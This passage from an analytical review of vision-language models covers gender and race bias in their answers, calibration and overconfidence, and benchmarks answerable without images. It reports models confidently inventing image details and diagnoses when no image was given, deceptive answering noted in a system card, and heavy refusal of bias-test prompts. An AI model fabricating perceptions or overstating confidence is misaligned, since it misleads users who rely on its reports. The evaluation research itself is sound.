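| Pilot | 7.0% | 12 to 42% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 12 to 18% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 42 to 67% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 3 to 12% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 3 to 28% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 60 to 88% |

A simple inherited link between occupation and gender would favour "female" for hairdressers, so it does not easily explain the models' answers. To see what the models had encoded, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared each visual token's internal vector with those of gendered words such as "mother" and "husband". They scored each token by taking the 20 nearest words and subtracting the share of male words from the share of female ones. For example, 14 female words and 6 male ones give a score of 0.4.

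For hairdressers and florists, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the output. When Qwen2-VL received only an occupation's name as text, the female signal for florists, nurses and librarians grew stronger in the late layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations originate in the vision encoder.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The text test measured word tokens and the image test measured visual tokens, which have different roles in the late layers. Other research found that visual tokens lose usable detail in the last third of the backbone. A general loss of detail cannot fully explain the result, though, because the male signal persisted or grew stronger. Treating an unspecified person as male is also common in written language, so a backbone could have learned it from text. The images might also have contributed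 to the result, if the image generator tends to give faceless figures a male build.

The researchers also compared Qwen2-VL before and after instruction tuning and found the same pattern both times, though it was milder before. Instruction tuning therefore probably didn't create the pattern. But the earlier version had already been trained on images, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the pattern began in the text-only Qwen2.

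The internal signal does affect the answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL and removed the direction that separates female from male words. The model then answered "female" for 6 of 20 pictures of nurses, down from 13. It answered "female" for none of the firefighters, before or after the removal.

### Matching the pictures

Bias is harder to test with pictures than with words, because photographs of men and women differ in more than gender. Hirota and colleagues give the example of kitchen utensils, which appear more often in pictures of women. A model that mentions cooking more often for women may therefore only be describing what is in the pictures.

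Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of one garment in a picture. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs. A different shirt could therefore have produced part of the 25-point gap in the office example.

Generated pictures allow closer matching. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, Howard and colleagues (2024) used sets of nearly identical images, such as pictures of a doctor that varied only in race and gender. They gave the models the same open-ended prompt for every image in a set. The depicted race, gender and physical characteristics significantly affected how toxic the models' text was and how often it included words associated with competence. A follow-up, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with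 Counterfactuals* (2024), notes that a VLM may add bias beyond what its language model already encodes.

Because the prompt and background stay the same, this design gives good evidence that the person's appearance changed the output. It cannot by itself show where the model learned to respond that way. The language model might link men with competence and apply that link once the encoder signals "man", or the encoder's vectors might already carry the link. Telling these two explanations apart requires running the same test in words on the original language model.

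Image generators also introduce errors. In *Edu-MMBias*, 10.5 per cent of the candidate pictures failed the checks. Of these, 64 per cent had distortions or blurring, 22 per cent did not match the intended attributes, and 14 per cent contained obvious stereotypes. Subtler stereotypes are harder to remove. If DALL-E tends to draw one group with more confident expressions, a VLM that responds only to expression will appear to discriminate by group.

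Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, avoid editing the picture and change the group inside the model. They train a linear classifier to recognise a group from the vectors that the vision system computes for labelled portraits. The classifier's weights give a direction d, and moving a vector along it makes the person look to the model like a member of another group:

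new vector = old vector − α · s · σ · d

Here α sets the strength, s is the classifier's estimate of the original group, and σ adjusts for the usual spread of values in that layer. The method then combines the model's next-word probabilities for the original and altered vectors, giving more weight to the more confident ones. It reduced gender bias about occupations by an average of 61 per cent on one benchmark and racial stereotyping by 48 per cent on another.

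This avoids pixel artefacts but does not fully solve the matching problem. The classifier learns from ordinary portraits, in which gender correlates with hair length, make-up and clothing, so the direction may change those too. The reductions show that the answers depend on visual signals related to group. A stereotype inherited from the backbone could also produce these reductions, because the backbone would have nothing to apply the stereotype to once the signal was removed.

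### When the model declines to answer

Many bias tests ask a model to judge the person in a picture, for example "Who is more intelligent?" Recent models often refuse to answer. Hirota and colleagues sampled 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks and checked the responses by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 per cent, and three open-weight models refused 35 to 94 per cent. The remaining answers may not be typical of how the model treats people in other tasks.

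Hirota and colleagues counted "Unsure" as a refusal. "Unsure" is the best available answer to a question about which of two strangers is more intelligent, so a high refusal rate is partly a sign of good behaviour. The rate doesn't show whether the model would apply a stereotype when the question gives no reason for caution.

In their guardrail-agnostic method, the user writes "I've attached my photo" and then asks for something unrelated to the photo. The three tasks are writing a short story about an imaginary person, explaining a term such as "entropy", and writing a set of multiple-choice exam questions. No model refused these requests. The researchers compared the results for users of different genders and races, with the other characteristics balanced across groups.

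For the stories, another language model extracts each character's job, education and similar attributes. The score for one attribute, such as "engineer", is

score = 100 × ½ · Σ | share from group − 1/k | ÷ (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of groups. If 60 of 100 engineers appear in stories for men and 40 in stories for women, the score is 100 × ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 20. The published figures average the scores over all attributes.

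| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 | 21.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 |

All 20 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored well above zero. The proprietary models generally scored lower than the others. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men and nurses in stories for women.

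An unbiased model would also score above zero. If a job appears in ten stories and each character who has it is equally likely to be a man or a woman, chance gives an average score of about 25. A job that appears once always scores 100. The published formula does not correct for this, so a model that invents more varied characters could score higher without being more biased. The effect is larger with seven racial groups than with two genders, which may be why the scores for race are so close together, between 16.8 and 27.8. The skew towards male mechanics and female nurses is better evidence of a stereotype than the total scores.

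The stories may also reflect a stereotype about the character instead of the user. Hirota and colleagues allow a model to give the character the user's gender and don't count that choice in the score. A model that writes about a woman for a female user and then makes her a nurse may only be applying a stereotype it already had in text. Comparing stories whose characters have the same gender would test this.

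Avoiding refusals therefore changes what the test measures. Scores on the three tasks barely correlated with one another (coefficients between −0.11 and 0.21), so a low score for stories does not show how the model would judge a job applicant's photograph.

### Faithful answers that still follow a stereotype

If VLMs show social bias because they neglect the image, grounding their answers better in the image should reduce that bias. *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,343 pairs of news images and open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored the answers for faithfulness to the image and for bias, though this method has weaknesses.

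| Model | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Bias (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 81.7 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.0 | 9.5 |
| PaliGemma | 67.9 | 19.6 |
| Aya Vision | 56.8 | 9.8 |

Across all 15 models, the published faithfulness and bias scores have a correlation of about 0.5, so the more faithful models tended to be more biased, possibly because a detailed answer contains more statements that could follow a stereotype. Narayanan and colleagues observe that Qwen2.5-VL tended to avoid describing people's demographic characteristics, which lowered its bias score but made its answers less informative. Higher faithfulness also appears with higher bias within single models. For example, LLaMA 3.2 11B scored 87.3 for faithfulness and 30.7 for bias on questions about occupation, but 74.8 and 9.8 on questions about race.

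The news photographs are not matched pairs, so the benchmark cannot show how much a person's group changed an answer. But there is a general reason why faithfulness and bias can go together. By Bayes' rule, a model that uses an image perfectly should update its expectations like this:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × how much better the image fits one answer than the other

Suppose a picture shows someone in scrubs in a hospital corridor, and a model must say whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. The clothes and setting fit both answers equally well, so the last factor is 1. If the model starts with odds of 2 to 1 that a man is a doctor and 1 to 4 that a woman is, it ends with a 67 per cent probability that the man is a doctor and a 20 per cent probability that the woman is. The stereotype determines the answer even though the model has used all the evidence about the job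 in the picture.

Now suppose the picture includes a name badge that is 100 times as likely on a doctor as on a nurse. The probability of being a doctor rises to 99.5 per cent for the man and 96.2 per cent for the woman, and the gap shrinks from 47 points to about 3. Better grounding would help only if there is a badge and the model overlooks it.

The starting odds might reflect real differences in who does which job, although a model's defaults can also contradict the employment figures, as in the answers about hairdressers. Even accurate odds for a group are weak evidence about the person in the picture. To be faithful to the picture, a model must answer that it does not show whether this is a doctor or a nurse, and the model will do so only if it treats its own guess as uncertain.

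## Whether overconfidence carries over

A wrong answer does less harm when the model expresses low confidence, because the user then knows to check it. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. A VLM could inherit this fault from its language model or acquire it during training on images.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

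calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90 per cent confidence and six are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.60 − 0.90|, or 0.30. If the model gives ten more answers with 60 per cent confidence and six are right, the gap for those answers is zero, and the error for all twenty is 0.15.

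The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same error. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows which one a model is.

A model's confidence can be computed from its token probabilities, such as 0.9 for option B, or stated in its output, such as "Confidence: 90%". The two may disagree because the model generates the stated figure one token at a time, like any other text.

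### Overconfidence in text-only models

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on confidence computed from token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but became overconfident after training to suit human preferences. One plausible reason is that this later training rewards the answer people like best, whether or not the probability the model gives it matches its chance of being right.

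Vision-language models could also inherit overconfidence, since many of their backbones overstate their confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found this in instruction-tuned language models, and one in which models trained to reason were better calibrated. Vicuna, one such backbone, averaged 58.9 per cent confidence and 37.5 per cent accuracy when Chen and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

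### Comparisons with the backbone

Few researchers have compared a VLM's calibration directly with that of its backbone. Chen and colleagues did so for four pairs of models on five sets of text-only questions. These are the average calibration errors over the five sets.

| Backbone | VLM | Backbone's error | VLM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.102 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.107 | 0.147 |
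| Llama 2 13B Chat | an early LLaVA | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.100 | 0.078 |

Two VLMs did worse than their backbones and two did better. Chen and colleagues conclude that image training has little effect on calibration for text.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion about the first pair. On questions from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions, Vicuna-7B's error was 0.201 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's was 0.420. For the same two models, Chen and colleagues reported 0.213 and 0.224 on MMLU, and 0.033 and 0.022 on ARC.

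The two groups also got conflicting results on accuracy. LLaVA was 14 points less accurate than Vicuna in Kim and colleagues' test but more accurate on both sources in Chen and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same published models, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the choice of questions or the scoring.

Most of the rise in calibration error that Kim and colleagues found reflects LLaVA's lower accuracy. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error, or 74 per cent for Vicuna and 82 per cent for LLaVA. Confidence therefore rose by 8 points while accuracy fell by 14. Calibration error also rose much less, from 0.071 to 0.120, when the researchers based confidence on how much repeated answers varied in meaning.

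Other results from the same experiments suggest that LLaVA had trouble with the format of text-only questions. Kim and colleagues left LLaVA unchanged but trained a small module to fill the empty image slots with vectors computed from the question. Accuracy on the MMLU and ARC questions rose from 39.8 to 62.2 per cent, above Vicuna's 53.9, and calibration error fell to 0.037. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 34 to 66 per cent. These two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

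Kim and colleagues also found a higher error for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.078) than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.034). But they used the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, so either the tuning or the images could explain the difference.

### Confidence before and after visual instruction tuning

None of these tests measures a VLM's confidence about pictures. The backbone has no earlier score on pictures to compare with. LLaVA-1.5 offers a partial substitute because it is trained in two stages, and the first leaves its backbone, Vicuna, unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after the first stage and again after instruction tuning, on seven sets of questions about images.

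They found no consistent change in calibration error, but their figures show that the models usually went from underconfident to overconfident. Average confidence was below accuracy in all 14 comparisons before instruction tuning and above it in 12 of the 14 afterwards. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the larger model's accuracy fell from 28.8 to 25.8 per cent while its confidence rose from 18.2 to 47.4 per cent.

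This suggests that overconfidence about images developed during instruction tuning and did not pass directly from Vicuna. However, the partly trained model may only have looked cautious. If four options share all the probability, the most likely one must have at least 25 per cent. The average was 18.2 per cent, which suggests that the model gave much of the probability to words that were not options. Instruction tuning would have raised the measured confidence just by teaching the model to answer in the expected form.

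### Confidence that stays high as accuracy changes

Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B questions about photographs, first showing it the photograph, then only a description that LLaVA had written, then a picture that an image generator had drawn from that description. The last column is an estimate that assumes overconfidence at every level.

| Input | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
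|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 | 97% |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 | 98% |
| New picture from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 | 99% |

Kim and colleagues argue that a visual signal makes the model's confidence more reliable. But the implied confidence hardly changes, so the calibration error seems to fall mainly because the model gets more answers right.

Xuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in stated confidence, except that the models were better calibrated on text. They gave ten VLMs the same problems as pictures and as text, for example a graph of a function or its equation. Nine of the ten had a higher calibration error with pictures. GPT-4.1's error was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 0.467 with pictures and 0.284 with text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 47.7 per cent of the problems from pictures, so if it was overconfident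 throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 95 per cent.

The exception was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025 that can work with the image as it reasons. Its error was 0.037 with pictures and 0.081 with text. A VLM built on a language model therefore need not state high confidence on pictures, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3 to show what made the difference.

A VLM's confidence should also fall when the picture gets worse. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence computed from token probabilities hardly changed. This may be partly because they averaged confidence over the whole response, including many words that are easy to predict whatever the picture shows.

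Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for being less confident about the noisy copy of an image than about the original. Afterwards, its confidence fell more when they added noise or covered part of the image. But it was still far too confident on a set of hard visual mathematics problems with undamaged images, where its calibration error fell only from 0.646 to 0.622.

### One number for two kinds of mistake

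An image also makes a single confidence figure ambiguous. Suppose a model reads a chart correctly 70 per cent of the time and, when it has done so, reasons correctly 90 per cent of the time. Not counting lucky answers, its chance of being right is

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

A model may misread a bar in a chart, reason fluently and validly from that misreading, and then state 90 per cent confidence, which reflects only the quality of the reasoning. If this happens regularly, the calibration error is 0.27.

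Even an accurate confidence estimate of 63 per cent doesn't show whether a model is more likely to misread a chart or to reason badly about it. A model that reads charts correctly 70 per cent of the time and reasons correctly from those readings 90 per cent of the time has the same overall chance of being right as one with the two figures reversed. A sharper image might help the first model but probably not the second.

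Xuan and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of error with a prompt. It asked the model to describe the image and state its confidence in the description, then solve the problem and state its confidence in the answer. Calibration error on pictures fell from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72-billion-parameter version, but both models remained badly overconfident.

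### How VL-Calibration trains two scores

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train the model to give separate scores. It describes the image, reasons, answers, and then rates its description and its reasoning from 0 to 10. After dividing the scores by 10 to get v and r, the method combines them with the harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so fluent reasoning cannot fully make up for an uncertain reading of the image. But it is not the probability that both steps are right. With v = 0.70 and r = 0.90, the harmonic mean is 0.79, well above the product, 0.63. For the harmonic mean to be 0.63 with r at 0.90, v would have to be about 0.48. Training the harmonic mean to match accuracy therefore prevents v and r from both being accurate probabilities.

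The model learns by reinforcement. It writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Leaving out a small adjustment for individual words, the main terms are

reward = correct − 2 · (combined confidence − correct)² − 0.4 · (v − visual certainty)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a combined confidence of 0.9 loses 1.62 points through the second term, while one with a combined confidence of 0.3 loses 0.18. On average, this penalty is smallest when the combined confidence equals the true chance of being right.

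The third term needs a measure of whether the description is accurate, and the training data have no labels for that. Xiao and colleagues substitute an estimate of visual certainty:

visual certainty = log(effect of hiding the image) − log(hesitation)

To measure the effect of hiding the image, the method masks 80 per cent of it and calculates the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities before and after. Hesitation is the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when many words are about equally likely. The method then rescales the result to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other responses in the same training batch.

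This estimate can be high even when the model misperceives the image. If the encoder represents a shadow as a chair, masking the shadow will change the description, and the model may still assign a high probability to the word "chair". The rescaling also puts the average target near 0.5 regardless of how accurate the descriptions are, so the estimate can rank descriptions but doesn't give the probability that each is right. With Gemini 3 Pro judging correctness, a correct caption had a higher estimate than an incorrect one 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

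### What the training improved

The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's average results on 13 benchmarks as the researchers added parts of the method.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 |
| One confidence score | 70.4% | 0.167 |
| Two scores, without the visual-certainty term | 70.1% | 0.164 |
| Two scores, with the visual-certainty term | 71.5% | 0.121 |
| Full method, with heavier penalties for poorly grounded words | 72.7% | 0.098 |

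Ordinary training with a single score produced about four-fifths of the reduction in calibration error. Asking for two scores made almost no difference until the visual score had its own target.

Higher accuracy also accounts for much of the improvement in calibration. Assuming again that the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 94 per cent. If its confidence had stayed there while accuracy rose to 72.7 per cent, calibration error would still have fallen to about 0.21.

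Some of the gain does come from lower confidence where an answer is more likely to be wrong. After the full training, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 76 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent before. When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from one benchmark, the trained model's average confidence was 0.22 and the original's was 0.70.

### Whether confidence follows the account of the image

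In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether this confidence depends on what the model has written about the image. They gave a model the picture, the question and a written account containing a description, reasoning and an answer, then measured its confidence.

Their trajectory-grounding score has two forms:

own-account score = average of (confidence with the model's own account − confidence with that account masked)

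paired score = average of (confidence given a sound account − confidence given a flawed one)

Both range from −1 to 1. A flawed account contains one error, which may be a false detail in the description, a faulty step in the reasoning or a wrong answer. If changing "four bars" to "five bars" in a description lowers the model's confidence from 0.85 to 0.80, the paired score for that case is 0.05.

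The table shows averages over ten benchmarks before and after VL-Calibration.

| Model | Calibration error | Own-account score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 → 0.116 | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.059 → 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 → 0.081 | 0.079 → −0.018 | 0.084 → 0.065 |

Calibration error fell by 73 per cent for the smaller model and 80 per cent for the larger one, but confidence still barely depended on whether the account was sound. After training, masking the model's own account even raised its confidence slightly. The paired score was lowest for errors in the description.

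A model can be well calibrated without checking its own answers, just by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose it is right on 90 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones. If it states 90 per cent confidence for every easy question and 40 per cent for every hard one, its calibration error is zero, and its right answers will tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

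The paired score may be too strict about errors in the description. Yang and colleagues changed the description but kept the reasoning and the correct answer, and the model could still see the picture. A model estimating whether the answer is right therefore has some reason to keep its confidence high.

This defence does not work for VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description. In a related test, Yang and colleagues replaced the description with a substantially different one and compared the model's confidence before and after. The original 4-billion-parameter model's confidence hardly changed in about 40 per cent of cases, while the trained version's hardly changed in 82 to 90 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The trained version's result is based on the average change in its visual and reasoning scores, so the visual score cannot have changed much in those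 cases.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) found that in four VLMs, the confidence attached to an answer can change while the answer stays the same.

The calibration errors that Yang and colleagues report match Xiao and colleagues' published figures for the same ten benchmarks to three decimal places, so they do not independently confirm those results. The size of the improvement is also uncertain for the 8-billion-parameter model. Xiao and colleagues give its error before training as 0.401 in their table and 0.204 in their text, and Yang and colleagues give 0.275 in another comparison.

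### Shared backbones and independent evidence

In that other comparison, Yang and colleagues checked whether weak grounding occurs outside the Qwen3-VL family. InternVL3.5-8B, from a different developer, had a paired score of 0.069, close to Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.084. But its backbone is Qwen3-8B, so, as they acknowledge, they tested different vision encoders but only one family of language model.

The agreement could mean that VLMs in general have this fault, or that both models inherited it from Qwen3. Testing the text-only Qwen3-8B on similar written accounts would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing a VLM with an unrelated backbone.

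A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly related models lose value as evidence. If the results of n models have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent models. Four VLMs with a correlation of 0.8 would count as 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2. The correlation here is invented, and researchers rarely estimate it, but a long list of VLMs may represent only a few backbones.

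Differences between VLMs that share a backbone are more informative, because the backbone alone cannot explain them. For example, Hirota and colleagues found a gap in gender bias between two VLMs built on Qwen2.5-7B.

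## Benchmarks that can be passed without the image

Two VLMs can get the same score on a visual test even if one reads images far better than the other. Suppose every question has four options. A model answers a share t of the questions from the text alone. It settles a share v of the rest by using the image, and guesses what remains:

accuracy = t + (1 − t) · [ v + (1 − v) ÷ 4 ]

| | t | v | Score with images | Score without images |
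|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backbone, weak vision | 60% | 20% | 76% | 70% |
| Weak backbone, strong vision | 20% | 60% | 76% | 40% |

The score without images, called the image-free baseline, tells the two apart. It also yields v, which is the share of the image-free errors that the image removes:

v = (score with images − score without) ÷ (100% − score without)

This is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent, for the first model and 36 ÷ 60, or 60 per cent, for the second. The formula assumes that an image never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

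How much the language model can contribute to a VLM's score depends on the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of the VLM LLaVA-OneVision in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with pictures, a larger language model raised the score more than enabling vision did. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the sizes, distances and numbers of objects in indoor videos, scores without vision stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from vision.

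### Filtering questions with text-only models

In 2024 two groups tried to remove the benchmark questions that a language model can answer by itself. The first built *MMStar*, described in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024). The researchers tested eight language models on six visual benchmarks. On ScienceQA, which consists of school science questions, 57.2 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of the models. Some benchmark questions, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contain their own answer.

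They also compared VLMs, run without images, to the language models inside them. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8 per cent on MMMU with images and still scored 43.6 per cent without them, while its backbone, Mixtral, scored 25.7 per cent. The researchers attribute such gaps between a VLM and its backbone to leakage, meaning that the VLM memorised test questions during image training. But image training also teaches a model to answer in the expected form. When Mixtral was given two worked examples before each question, which reduce refusals and show the format, its score rose to 35.1 per cent. This halves the gap on MMMU. Over all six benchmarks, the examples cut the gap from 14 points to 5.

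To build MMStar, the researchers kept only questions that at most two of eight language models answered correctly. This reduced 22,401 questions to 11,607, from which experts chose 1,500. Language models then scored close to chance on these 1,500, which the researchers take as proof that the questions require an image. But the eight models used for filtering were almost certain to average a low score, because if they gave the same answers again, at most two in eight, or 25 per cent, would be correct. The other 14 language models provide better evidence. None scored above 26.4 per cent, and chance is 24.6 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the eight, scored only 12.2 per cent, probably because it often refused to answer.

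In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU more cautiously. They had four language models try each question ten times without the image, and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. Experts then raised the number of options from four to ten, and a further version put the whole question into a screenshot. GPT-4o scored 64.7 per cent with four options, 54.0 per cent with ten and 49.7 per cent on the screenshots. Part of the drop between four and ten options occurs because random guessing falls from 24.9 to 12.8 per cent. When chance is subtracted and the scores are rescaled so that a perfect score is still 100, GPT-4o falls only from 53 to 47 per cent.

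This kind of filter can become outdated. The language models used to screen MMMU-Pro date from 2024, and a stronger backbone may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the image. The questions are also public, so later models may have been trained on them.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

The term "mirage" comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to models without any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro said there were exactly 98 people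 in a crowd.

Adding "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", a typical instruction in evaluations, to the prompt raised the mirage rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. Responses mentioned the missing image more often in the models' public chat interfaces than in developers' programming interfaces. But mirages returned in the chat interfaces when a line was added stating that the message had one attachment.

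The measure may overcount mirages. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every response that did neither counted as a mirage, even if it did not describe a picture. The examples in the paper are unmistakable, but Asadi and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5's judgments against human labels.

In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, including heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent attention. Because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, the test is a poor guide to how often a model would invent a diagnosis without being told this. It does fairly imitate software that loses a file but still reports it as uploaded.

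OpenAI had already measured the problem in its own models, with very different results. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 9 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so the test resembled the training. Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues' set of 200 questions, covers many more kinds of picture than CharXiv.

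The improvement also did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. The company traced this partly to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to mention the missing image. Benchmark prompts often include such instructions. For example, Asadi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts required the model to choose exactly one option.

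Tests of whether a model abstains when it should also need an image-free baseline. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined MM-UPD, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable visual questions. On one part of the benchmark, a text-only classifier ranked every unanswerable question above every answerable one, because the developers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting options or using standard wording. A model could pass that part by recognising the wording, without checking the image.

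### Mirage scores and chance

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks with the images left out and no mention of their absence. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks, and medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

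The ratio gives credit for luck. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9 per cent, and 76.0 per cent with them, for a mirage score of 0.63. Asadi and colleagues describe the version they used as having four options, so a random guesser would get 25 per cent. Subtracting that from both figures gives

(47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25) = 0.45

The same calculation is possible for three of the models on three of the tests. The other two tests, MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MicroVQA (microscopy), have five options per question, so random guessing would average 20 per cent.

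| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
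| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still a large share for tests meant to measure vision. Every model did much better than chance without images.

The figures in Asadi and colleagues' paper contradict its claim that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 percentage points on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1 per cent without them, and 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 37.9 per cent without them. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, the claim would mean little even if true. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing gets about half of them right, and images cannot add more than the other half.

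### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no vision, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it scored higher than every leading VLM they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent. It also wrote explanations describing what the X-rays supposedly showed.

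Unlike the radiologists, the model had been trained on questions from the same source, so it could learn which findings are usually the right answer and how the wrong options tend to be worded. Holding back the test questions does not remove this advantage, because the same process produced the training and test questions. The result shows that a model can pass ReXVQA by learning patterns in how its questions are written. The experiment did not test whether the leading VLMs relied on those patterns.

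Brown and colleagues propose this kind of training as a routine check for people who build benchmarks. Many benchmarks have no training set, so the method uses the test set. It splits the questions into five groups, trains a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tests it on the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. The table gives the average scores of Qwen2-7B before and after this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the right one.

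| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
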